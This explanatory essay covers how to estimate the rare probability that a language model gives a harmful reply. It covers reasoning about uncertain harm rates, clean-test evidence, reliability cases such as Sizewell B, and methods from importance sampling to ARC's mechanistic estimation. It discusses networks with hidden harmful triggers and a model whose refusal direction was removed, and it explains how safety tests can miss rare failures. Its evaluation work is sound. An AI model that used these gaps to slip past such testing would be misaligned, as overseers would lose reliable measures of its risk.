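This is close to one in a million, but about 85% of it comes from the 1% suspicion of a fault. The rate the developer thinks most likely is about twelve times lower.

In general, if a speaker gives credence c_i to the possibility that the harm rate is r_i, the overall probability is the average of r over those credences:

P(harm on the next query) = c_1 × r_1 + c_2 × r_2 + … = E[r]

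The speaker may be unsure of r because nobody knows what users will ask, or because nobody has worked out what the weights do with a known D. Both kinds of doubt go into the credences, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, explains that the figure has to be this average because someone who gave any other figure for the next query could be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

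The average can also differ from the rate under the speaker's best guess. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, complain that engineers still confuse variation in the world with gaps in their own knowledge. In their example, a structure fails if the load exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow bell curves, so the failure probability is 0.0027. But engineers rarely know such averages exactly. Suppose the average strength were equally likely to be 45 or 55. The failure probability would be 0.0101 if it were 45 and 0.0006 if it were 55, so the overall probability would be 0.0054, twice the figure for the best guess of 50.

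### Three ways to reach one in a million

Suppose three developers each expect a million independent queries, and each gives an overall probability of one in a million. Their reasons differ:

- Case A: the developer knows that the rate is exactly one in a million.
- Case B: the developer has a credence of one in a million that the network always does harm, and otherwise thinks it never does.
- Case C: the developer has a credence of one in 1,000 that the rate is one in 1,000, and otherwise thinks it is zero.

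(These cases are separate from the earlier networks A, B and C, whose harm rates were all known to be 1%.)

| | Case A: known rate | Case B: always or never | Case C: one in 1,000 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability for the next query | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected number of harmful replies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.632 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Expected number if there is at least one | 1.6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

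The two engineers with the 20-bit network were in almost the same position. The one who tossed coins knew the rate, as in case A. The one with the tangled weights expected the same string of twenty 0s every time, so that network would either always do harm or never do it, as in case B.

If each query has an overall probability q of a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n independent queries lies between q and 1 − (1 − q)^n. It can't be lower than q, because the first query alone has that probability of harm. It is highest when the speaker knows the rate r, because 1 − (1 − r)^n rises ever more slowly as r grows, so spreading credence over several rates with the same average can only lower the result. Someone who hears "one in a million" and "a million queries" can therefore conclude only that the probability of any harm is between 0.000001 and 0.632.

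This probability is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful replies, and the footnote by Angell and colleagues mentioned earlier equates the two. For a known rate, equating them is fairly harmless, since it gives 1 instead of 0.632. But for an overall probability, it gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in case C and a million in case B.

### Learning from clean tests

Suppose each developer tests the network on 10,000 queries drawn from D and finds no harm. In case A the overall probability of harm stays the same, because the developer already knew the rate. In case B it falls to zero, because the first safe reply proves that the network doesn't always do harm.

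Case C takes a little more arithmetic. If the rate were one in 1,000, the probability of 10,000 safe replies would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. If the rate were zero, it would be 1. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in the bad rate falls to

(0.001 × 0.000045) / (0.001 × 0.000045 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-8

Multiplying by the bad rate itself, one in 1,000, gives an overall probability of about 4.5 × 10^-11, roughly 22,000 times lower than before the tests.

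After a single harmful reply, the developers' estimates would differ just as sharply. The probability of a harmful reply to the next query would stay at one in a million in case A, rise to one in 1,000 in case C, and rise to 1 in case B. Someone who knew only the original figure of "one in a million" could not work out which change was right.

### What 99% confidence in a low rate is worth

Developers may prefer to state a limit and their confidence in it, such as "we are 99% confident that the rate is at most one in a million". Bishop and colleagues calculate the highest overall probability consistent with that statement alone. If y is the claimed limit and x is the developers' doubt about it, their confidence that the rate is at most y is 1 − x.

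To find the worst case, move all the credence to the highest rates that the statement allows. The credence of 1 − x goes to a rate of exactly y, and the remaining x goes to a rate of 1, which means certain failure. The average is then

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.000001, this is 0.01000099, or about one in a hundred. The 1% doubt accounts for nearly all of it, so lowering the claimed limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference. To guarantee an overall probability of one in a million this way, a speaker who claimed a limit of one in 10 million would need 99.99991% confidence in it.

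Few people who are 99% confident in a network think that it will fail every time if they are wrong. If they could also rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, the worst-case probability of failure would drop to about 11 in a million. A listener should therefore ask how high the failure rate might be if the claim is false, which people seldom mention.

Tests can provide this kind of confidence. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a program that handles 4,602 test demands without failure supports 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. Their number follows from starting with equal credence in all rates from 0 to 1. After n tests without failure, the credence that the rate exceeds y is (1 − y)^(n+1), and for y = 0.001 this first drops below 1% when n is 4,602. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests without failure. The calculation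 assumes that the testers notice every failure and choose tests with the same probabilities as in real use, and any doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence.

A person who starts from those equal credences also has a definite overall probability after n tests, 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.0002 for 4,602 tests. Someone who hears only "99% confident that it is below 0.001" doesn't know how the remaining 1% is divided among the higher rates, so they have to allow for a probability of 0.011, about 50 times as high.

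Failure-free tests also help someone who began with a confidence statement. In the analysis by Bishop and colleagues, one expert is 99% confident, before any tests, that a program's failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case overall probability of failure is then 0.0105. It falls to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure, because even one success rules out a program that always fails, and 50 make very high failure rates unlikely.

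By the same formula, 99% confidence in a rate of one in a million, followed by 10,000 clean tests, gives a worst case of about 1.4 in a million. Nearly all the support for this figure comes from the initial 99% confidence. On their own, 10,000 clean tests show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three in 10,000. A developer who has no good reason for the initial confidence gains little from the formula.

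Bishop and colleagues also warn against using a limit on the probability of failure on one demand to calculate the probability of failure over many. If every query independently had the worst-case probability of harm from the earlier example, one in a hundred, the probability of 1,000 safe replies would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Yet a speaker who is 99% confident that the rate is at most one in a million must give 1,000 safe replies a probability of at least 0.989. Most of the one in a hundred was doubt about the network as a whole, which applies once to all the queries rather than separately to each.

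### Sizewell B

British nuclear experts met this problem in the early 1990s, when they had to license the Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system, which was meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency, depended on software. The original requirement allowed it to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts couldn't agree that the evidence from development, testing and code analysis was strong enough.

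The assessors then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant. A simpler system without software could also shut the reactor down, and they found they could claim higher reliability for it than before. The plant would therefore be safe enough if the software failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. The regulators accepted that figure on the basis of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Some time after the regulators licensed the reactor, engineers ran a large set of realistic tests, which supported the figure with high confidence.

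According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts seemed to reason in some of the discussion that, because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat this more cautious figure as certain. By the formula, an expert has to be 99.91% confident of one in 10,000 for the overall probability to be at most one in 1,000 in the worst case. "Fairly confident" suggests much less than that, and nobody had stated how confident the assessors were or needed to be.

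As a remedy, some members of a government study group, chaired by one of the paper's authors, later suggested a companion to the principle in British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the second principle, assessors should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the risk is that low. Regulators hadn't adopted the second principle when the paper appeared, though their revised nuclear guidance asked for independent checks to build confidence.

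### Credence that there are no faults at all

The worst-case overall probability never falls below the claimed limit y, however many clean tests the expert in these calculations sees. If the expert also stated a confidence in some lower limit, enough clean tests would bring the worst case down towards that limit. But Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities. They think experts would be more comfortable stating a credence that the program has no faults, which would make its failure rate exactly zero. With any such credence above zero, however small, enough clean tests can bring the worst case as close to zero as one likes.

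Engineers often call this credence the probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why it matters for a product with heavy use. If P_0 is the credence in no faults, then over T uses

P(no failure) = P_0 + (1 − P_0) × P(no failure in T uses, if faulty)

The result is at least P_0, however large T is. With a known failure rate above zero, by contrast, the probability of no failure shrinks towards zero as T grows. They compare three products over their whole working lives:

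| Product | Uses | No failure, at one in a million | No failure, at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | 0.99994 | 0.99999994 |
| Critical system in a type of airliner, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million | 0.027 | 0.996 |
| Critical system in a type of car, a million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | almost 0 | 0.05 |

With a 90% credence that the system has no dangerous faults, the figure would be at least 0.90 in every row. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, makes the same point using 99% confidence. A known failure rate would have to be about one in 10,000 to give 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands, one in a million for 10,000 demands, and about one in 100 billion for a billion chatbot queries. A 99% credence that the system is perfect would be enough to give that confidence for any number of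 demands.

That credence doesn't show how bad the remaining 1% would be. Bertolino and Strigini's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. If a program may be "perfectly unreliable" in this way, as in case B, one realistic test is enough to find the fault or rule it out.

They think a high credence in perfection is plausible only for very simple programs that people have checked thoroughly, or for a narrow kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. Popular word processors don't qualify, and neither does a language model that samples its replies. The formula for choosing tokens gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful text short enough to fit in a reply also has a probability above zero. Rounding aside, r(D) can't be zero unless the service restricts which tokens the software may pick. At most, a developer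 can hope for what Zhao calls "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that nobody could distinguish it from zero using any feasible run of successes.

Zhao also separates two meanings of the probability of perfection. It can be the share of faultless programs among all those a development process would produce, or it can be someone's confidence that one particular program is faultless. The share might be good evidence for the confidence, but nobody has measured it for networks with hidden triggers. This was the problem with the 50% in Neyman's example.

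How much credence someone gives to zero faults before testing can matter more than a million tests. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that if someone spreads credence smoothly over all possible rates, any exact "always" or "never" has a probability of zero. No number of clean tests can then raise it. Suppose one person spreads credence equally over all fault rates, and another puts half on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half equally. After a million safe replies, the first person still gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, while the second is almost certain of it.

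| | Equal credence in all rates | Half on a rate of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability for the next query | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Probability that the next billion replies are all safe | 0.1% | 99.9999% |

Both people reasoned correctly from the same tests. The enormous gap comes from the half that one of them put on zero, so that part of the claim most needs evidence.

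### The case for a single number

One can object that none of this matters to a person with a decision to make. Kyburg gives the argument in general form. To compare two actions, work out the expected value of each by considering every hypothesis i, with credence c_i, and every outcome w, with value U(w):

Σ_i c_i × Σ_w P_i(w) × U(w) = Σ_w P(w) × U(w)

Here P_i(w) is the probability of outcome w under hypothesis i, and P(w) is the average of P_i(w) weighted by the credence in each hypothesis. Averaging removes the hypotheses and leaves only the overall probability of each outcome.

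In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) agrees about single bets. Pearl imagines a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails, and the rest fair. For one bet on the first toss, you should treat a coin from this machine like a coin from your pocket. Similarly, a panel reviewing methods for assessing earthquake risk says in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* that a sensible person would bet the same way on a coin just before the toss and just after it, while the coin is still covered.

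The objection holds for the next query. All three developers should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $1 million if that query ends in harm. The objection also holds for a million queries if every harmful reply costs the same. If each one costs $1,000, the expected total cost is $1,000 for all three developers.

A single figure fails when the loss depends on the total number of harmful replies. For example, an operator might have enough money set aside to compensate ten users, and go bankrupt if it has to compensate more.

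| Outcome over a million queries | Case A: known rate | Case B: always or never | Case C: one in 1,000 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one harmful reply | 0.632 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than ten | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than 10,000 | practically 0 | 1 in a million | practically 0 |

Case A is the greatest risk for an operator who can't afford any harm. Case C is the greatest risk for one with enough money to cover the harm from ten harmful replies, and case B is the greatest risk for one with enough to cover 10,000.

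Copies of one network share its faults. If two companies each send the same network one independent query, the probability that both get a harmful reply is the average of r², which is one in a trillion in case A, one in a million in case B, and one in a billion in case C. Squaring the overall probability gives the right answer only in case A. For an insurer with a thousand such customers, losses largely even out in case A, but in case C a high rate would affect all of them at once.

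A single figure is also not enough when the decision-maker could investigate first, because it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty could be reduced. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or improving the model, and aleatory if they don't.

Suppose the operator can release the network now, or test it on 10,000 queries first and cancel the release if any reply is harmful. Releasing it now leads to one expected harmful reply in all three cases. Testing first reduces this number to 0.99 in case A, zero in case B, and about 0.00005 in case C. In case A, the operator also has a 1% probability of cancelling for no good reason. The tests are nearly useless in case A and very valuable in the other two, although the overall probability before testing was the same.

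The National Academies' earthquake panel reached a related conclusion. It advises a builder to use the average risk if the estimate is unlikely to change during the life of the project. If it may change, the builder should take possible changes into account, because a higher estimate can exceed a legal limit and force expensive rebuilding, while a lower one saves little. The estimate may change for an operator in case C, since one harmful reply would raise it a thousandfold.

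Kyburg could accept all these examples. His article argues against the idea that "probabilities of probabilities" need special machinery, and every calculation above needs only an ordinary joint distribution over rates and outcomes. But the operator needs that whole distribution, and Kyburg concedes that reducing it to separate parts may lose information. Pearl also takes being unsure of a probability to mean that something we are likely to learn would change it a lot. After one toss lands heads, the probability of another head is still 50% for the pocket coin, but 99% for the coin from the faulty machine.

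### When a credence is about a frequency

All three cases assume that a long-run rate exists and that the developer is unsure what it is. Someone who thinks all probabilities are credences might doubt that such a rate exists. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows when that person can still talk about an unknown rate.

The theorem needs the speaker to regard the replies as exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference. For example, "harmful, safe, safe" must be exactly as probable as "safe, safe, harmful". Course notes from McGill University (2023) give the exact statement. If an endless series of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution π over rates θ from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular order of k harmful replies among n,

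P = ∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k) π(dθ)

The speaker must therefore reason as if each reply were a toss of the same biased coin, with π as the credence about its bias. As the series goes on, the share of harmful replies approaches a limit, and π is also the speaker's credence about that limit. For a single query, with k = n = 1, the formula gives the average of θ, which is the overall probability. Cases A, B and C are three choices of π that give the same average.

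So a person who regards the replies as exchangeable can always read "one in a million" as an average of possible frequencies, weighted by their credences, but can read it as the frequency itself only in case A. In case B, they know in advance that the frequency will be 0 or 1, not one in a million. The National Academies panel warns that the theorem shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty but doesn't help people separate them in practice or make decisions.

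Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a chatbot. An operator who expects riskier questions as the tax deadline approaches thinks the order matters, though replies within one ordinary week might be close to exchangeable. The clerk with tomorrow's list knows that query 17 is about tax and query 18 is about soup, and so has a reason to treat them differently, but may still regard the replies to all the tax questions as exchangeable.

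The exact theorem also requires a series that could go on forever. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains that it holds only approximately for a finite series. Suppose a network has just two possible inputs, exactly one of which produces a harmful reply, and a tester runs both in random order. The replies are exchangeable because "harmful, safe" and "safe, harmful" are equally likely, but no mixture of biased coins always gives exactly one harmful reply out of two.

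The error is smaller for longer series. *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain* (2019) reports Diaconis and Freedman's result that the error is at most about 4N/(N + K) for N replies from an exchangeable series of N + K. This limit is 0.4% for 1,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs to the 20-bit network. An error of that size hardly matters to a claim about a probability of 5%, but it could be much larger than a probability of one in a million.

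The difference can even reverse what a tester should conclude from a harmful reply. In any mixture of biased coins, a harmful reply either raises the probability of another or leaves it unchanged. But if a tester tries each input to the 20-bit network once, and knows that only one produces a harmful reply, finding it means that none of the remaining inputs will. Live traffic is closer to the endless series, because the same query can arrive again and there is no fixed last one. For a chatbot, changes in what people ask are therefore usually more likely to violate the theorem's assumptions than the series being finite.

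## What testing and analysis of the weights can establish

If a developer has fully specified D as a procedure a computer can follow, and has chosen a harm detector, then the harm rate r(D) is a mathematical constant and any uncertainty about it is logical. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by methods ranging from running the network on random inputs to proving theorems about its weights.

### Random testing and O'Hagan's objection

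Random testing has the fewest requirements. The tester draws N inputs from D, runs the network on each, and reports the share of harmful outputs, without having to look at the weights. This share estimates r(D) with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N). If r is about one in a million, reducing the standard error to 10% of r takes about 100 million runs.

The tester supplies the randomness, as with the random bases in the prime number test, and r(D) itself stays fixed.

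In 1987 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan criticized estimation by random draws, usually called Monte Carlo, in a short paper titled *Monte Carlo Is Fundamentally Unsound*. He objected that the method averages the outputs and ignores which inputs produced them, along with anything else the tester knows about the function. If the same input is drawn twice, its output counts twice, although running a deterministic network again on the same input reveals nothing new.

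The 20-bit network shows how much information this can waste. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and the tester knows that exactly one is harmful but not which one. If 1,000 runs happen to include the harmful input once, the Monte Carlo estimate is one in 1,000, even though the tester already knew that the rate was one in 1,048,576.

O'Hagan preferred to state what one believes about the function, for instance that similar inputs give similar outputs, and to update those beliefs with each run. This can save many runs if the beliefs are right. Random draws need no such beliefs, because the formula for the standard error holds for any network as long as the draws come from D. This is an advantage for language models, where a small change in wording can have a large effect. Somebody who disagrees with the developer about how the network works can also still accept the result.

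The other methods all use some knowledge of the network to get by with fewer runs, and they differ in what goes wrong when that knowledge is mistaken.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which harm is more common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x) in the definition of the harm rate:

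r(D) = Σ D(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing inputs from q, multiplying each result by the weight D(x)/q(x), and taking the mean. On average, this estimate equals r(D), provided that q gives some probability to every harmful input that D can produce.

In the simple version of the 20-bit network, anyone can read the harmful input off the weights. If all inputs are equally likely, the tester already knows the answer, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Instead of tossing fair coins, the tester makes each bit match the harmful input with probability 0.9, so the harmful input turns up in 0.9^20, or about 12%, of draws. Each occurrence is given a weight of only (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078. In 1,000 draws the tester can expect about 122 harmful outputs, which give an estimate of 0.95 in a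 million with a standard error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need around 145 million draws to be as precise.

The best choice is q(x) = D(x) × h(x) / r(D), but writing it down requires knowing r(D). For a network without sampling, every draw from this q would be harmful and have a weight of exactly r(D), so a single draw would give r(D).

A bad choice of q can fail without warning. Suppose the 20-bit network has a second harmful input, the exact opposite of the one the tester knows about. The true rate is now 1.9 in a million. But q produces the opposite string with probability 0.1^20, or 10^-20, so the tester will almost certainly never see it and will report 0.95 in a million with a small standard error. The method is still correct on average, because in the one case in 10^20 when the string does appear, the estimate is extremely large. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem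 "under-coverage" in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

If the tester takes half the draws from D and half from the special distribution, no importance weight can exceed 2, which rules out absurd estimates. The tester still has to find the missing string by sampling from D.

### Four methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that never search for a harmful input. They used three small language models, all standard transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. As a stand-in for harmful output, they estimated how often a particular token gets the highest score.

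Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each of their eight recipes for random text. They then chose tokens at random from those with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, usually 256 for each model and recipe. Each method could use about 2^16 runs (65,536) to estimate these rates. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce the most common of these tokens 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times. Even the "true" rates are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a rate of 10^-9 comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

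Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's score, and makes the helpful ones more common. It treats each position in the input separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

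The other two look at what happens inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate:

- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final scores. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs it gets about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and it reports the share in which the target wins.
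- Gaussian logit difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and reads off the probability that the gap closes. Wu and Hilton included it as a simple baseline.

They scored each estimate q of a true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes falsely reassuring underestimates more heavily. The table gives the average loss over the eight recipes. "Best constant" gives the same well-chosen estimate for every token, which is about all that plain sampling allows here.

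| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate that is 11 times too high or about 4 times too low has a loss of 1.48. Wu and Hilton also measured squared error on a logarithmic scale. For the 4-layer model, their figures correspond to a typical error of a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD, 12 for GLD and 14 for the best constant.

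Losses differed widely between recipes, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that set up a simple pattern to continue, but 2.30 for strings of capitalised words from computer code, where the best constant had a loss of 2.49. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smallest model and worse on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because the combined effect of several tokens is further from the sum of their separate effects in larger models.

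These scores are probably better than a developer could expect in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the other tokens, whose true rates they knew. A developer with a new network and one harmful behaviour has no known rates to which they could fit such a curve.

Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), remain more interested in methods like QLD. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why with the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling returns zero, whereas treating the output bits as random immediately gives a sensible estimate. But QLD assumes that its two parts are independent, and more runs don't remove the error this introduces. When Wu and Hilton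 gave QLD a much larger computing budget, it improved for a while and then levelled off at a loss still worse than that of importance sampling.

The paper lists two main limits of its experiments. The tokens in each input were independent of each other, which is never true of real text, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a simple filter could block.

### Reaching a rare behaviour in steps

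If a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can approach it in stages. In the simple 20-bit network, the neuron's total measures how close an input comes to being harmful. With all inputs equally likely, the total reaches 6 on 2.07% of inputs. Of these inputs, 6.2% reach 8; of those that reach 8, 1.55% reach 10; and of those that reach 10, one in 21 reaches 11, the harmful total. Multiplying the four shares gives the share of all inputs that are harmful, 1/1,048,576, although each of the four is above 1%.

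Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea to ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They start with prompts from an exactly specified D and measure how severe each reply is. Then they keep the prompts with the most severe replies, use a random walk to generate more prompts whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat. If they kept the top tenth of 100 prompts five times, and 40 of the next 100 reached the target severity, the estimated probability of reaching it with a prompt from D would be 0.1^5 × 0.4, or 4 in a million. Some of their estimates took only 200 runs.

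They studied replies that are far too long or repetitive, and a program can score how long or repetitive a reply is. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 can't guide the random walk, because it doesn't show whether a step has come closer to a bad reply. The method would also fail on the tangled version of the 20-bit network if that network's outputs were the same for near misses as for every other harmless input.

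Eshra and colleagues use an unusual D, defined by a rule that turns a short list of random numbers into tokens using the way another language model arranges its vocabulary. Anyone with the rule can reproduce D exactly. Basing the rule on a different model changed their estimates a great deal. They state that their figures are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

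### Rare replies to a single query

Importance sampling also works when the query x is fixed and the reply varies. It then estimates h(x), which the weights, the temperature and the query completely determine. The tester draws replies from a less safe model and weights each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the less safe one.

That ratio is a product over all the tokens in the reply, so small differences build up. If the two models differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A few replies with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

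Angell and colleagues made their less safe models by steering: they averaged a model's internal activity over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote its reply. To keep the ratios from becoming extreme, they could mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens, since later tokens then contribute a ratio of 1. For most queries, 1,000 replies from these models gave results close to those from 10,000 replies from the original model. Overall, they estimated that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

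Yang and colleagues changed the weights by training a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, while penalising it for moving too far from the original at each token. For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, such as the appearance of a particular token, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the training. For GPT-2, the smaller of their two models, they then needed only 128 replies per estimate. For events with probabilities below 10^-7, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

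A factor of 16 is quite good for a one-in-a-billion event. But Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, and they used models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. If a large model could word a harmful plan in thousands of ways, nobody could check whether the altered copy produces all of those wordings or only the easiest ones.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

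In 2026 Pernice and Aranguri proposed a method called logit path extrapolation. It also uses a less safe model, but with no weights to correct for the change. They studied Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, together with a version from which somebody had removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. At each token they blended the two models' scores:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

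At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. In between, harmful replies are common enough to count. Pernice and Aranguri noticed that once the share of harmful replies is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fit a line to the shares they can measure and extend it to α = 1. For example, if 10% of replies are harmful at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the extended line gives a share of one in 100,000 for the original model.

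The test started with a standard set of 200 harmful requests and kept those that got no harmful reply from the model in 100 attempts. Some of these got at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts, and the rest got none. The method separated these two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling did.

The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests, which a method can do almost perfectly even if every probability it gives is ten times too low. The comparison with importance sampling also slightly favors the new method, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled replies directly from the less safe model, without the refinements that Angell and colleagues used to control the ratios.

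The estimate depends on the line staying straight at values of α where nobody can measure it. In the example above, if the line became twice as steep beyond α = 0.7, the true probability would be one in 100 million, and drawing more replies at lower values of α wouldn't reveal this. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common. They suggest applying the method to whole test procedures as well as to single prompts. If a procedure draws its prompts from D, the same steps would estimate r(D).

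### Passing a distribution through the layers

A mechanistic estimate of a network's average behaviour comes from its weights rather than from running it on sample inputs. ARC's simplest version follows a whole distribution through the network one layer at a time.

The method first describes the inputs with a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with a list of means μ and a table of covariances Σ. Multiplying by a layer's weights W gives another Gaussian, with means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, so this step is exact. Most networks then apply a simple non-linear function to each number, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian, so the method calculates its means and covariances and replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. After the last layer, the method uses the final Gaussian to calculate the probability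 that the detector's score is above the cut-off.

An example with a single number shows how large the approximation's error can be. Suppose the number entering the non-linear step is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After negative values become zero, the result has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. The approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation. This Gaussian puts a 25% probability on negative numbers, which can't occur. It also puts the probability of a value above 3 at about 4 in a million, which is about 300 times lower than the true probability of 1,350 in a million.

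A worse problem arises when two layers repeat the same calculation. The Alignment Research Center gives an example that it credits to Thomas Read. Let g be a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no visible pattern. The first layer takes x and outputs both x and g(x). The second layer calculates g(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1.

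A layer-by-layer estimate can't capture the relation between x and g(x), because g is too complicated. After the first layer, it treats the copy of g(x) as a coin toss unrelated to x. At the second layer, it gives a probability of 0.5 that this coin toss matches another one, when the true value is 1. If harm required 20 such comparisons to succeed, each with its own function, the estimate would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million, for a network that always does harm.

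ARC's remedy is to notice that both layers depend on the same value and model that value once. This requires describing all the layers together instead of one at a time, which ARC hasn't worked out how to do in general.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses random sampling as the standard for such estimates. Averaging the network's outputs on k random inputs gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by k. The "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an estimator working from the weights can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, given a good enough explanation of the network's structure.

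More precisely, each type of network should have one estimator, and each setting of the weights should have an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. People don't need to understand this explanation, since only the estimator has to use it.

This formulation has a loophole, because the explanation could just be the right answer. ARC closes it by giving the network an additional input, called a context, and asking for the average output in a context chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

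Such an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC adds a version in which a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation as the weights change. This takes about as much compute as the training itself.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose a network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling alone would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator with the same information returns 100/2^n, which for 20 bits is about 0.0001. It counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, because nothing it has found in the network's structure suggests that they behave like the tested ones.

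If the 100 inputs were drawn at random, the sampling estimate is far more sensible than 100/2^n, because a network whose average was 0.95 or less would give 100 ones in a row at most 0.6% of the time. ARC still holds that an estimator without an explanation should return 100/2^n. It believes that a network which always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, that this reason has a short explanation, and that an estimator can return 1 only if it has the explanation, whereas sampling shows only that a reason exists.

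The mechanistic approach is most attractive when harm is rare. In another of ARC's examples, an output counts as a catastrophe only if it has three properties, each with a probability of one in a million. If the properties were known to be independent, an estimator could multiply their probabilities and get 10^-18 after about 3 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 10^18. If the properties had a common cause, this estimate would be far too low, as in the earlier example with 20 directions.

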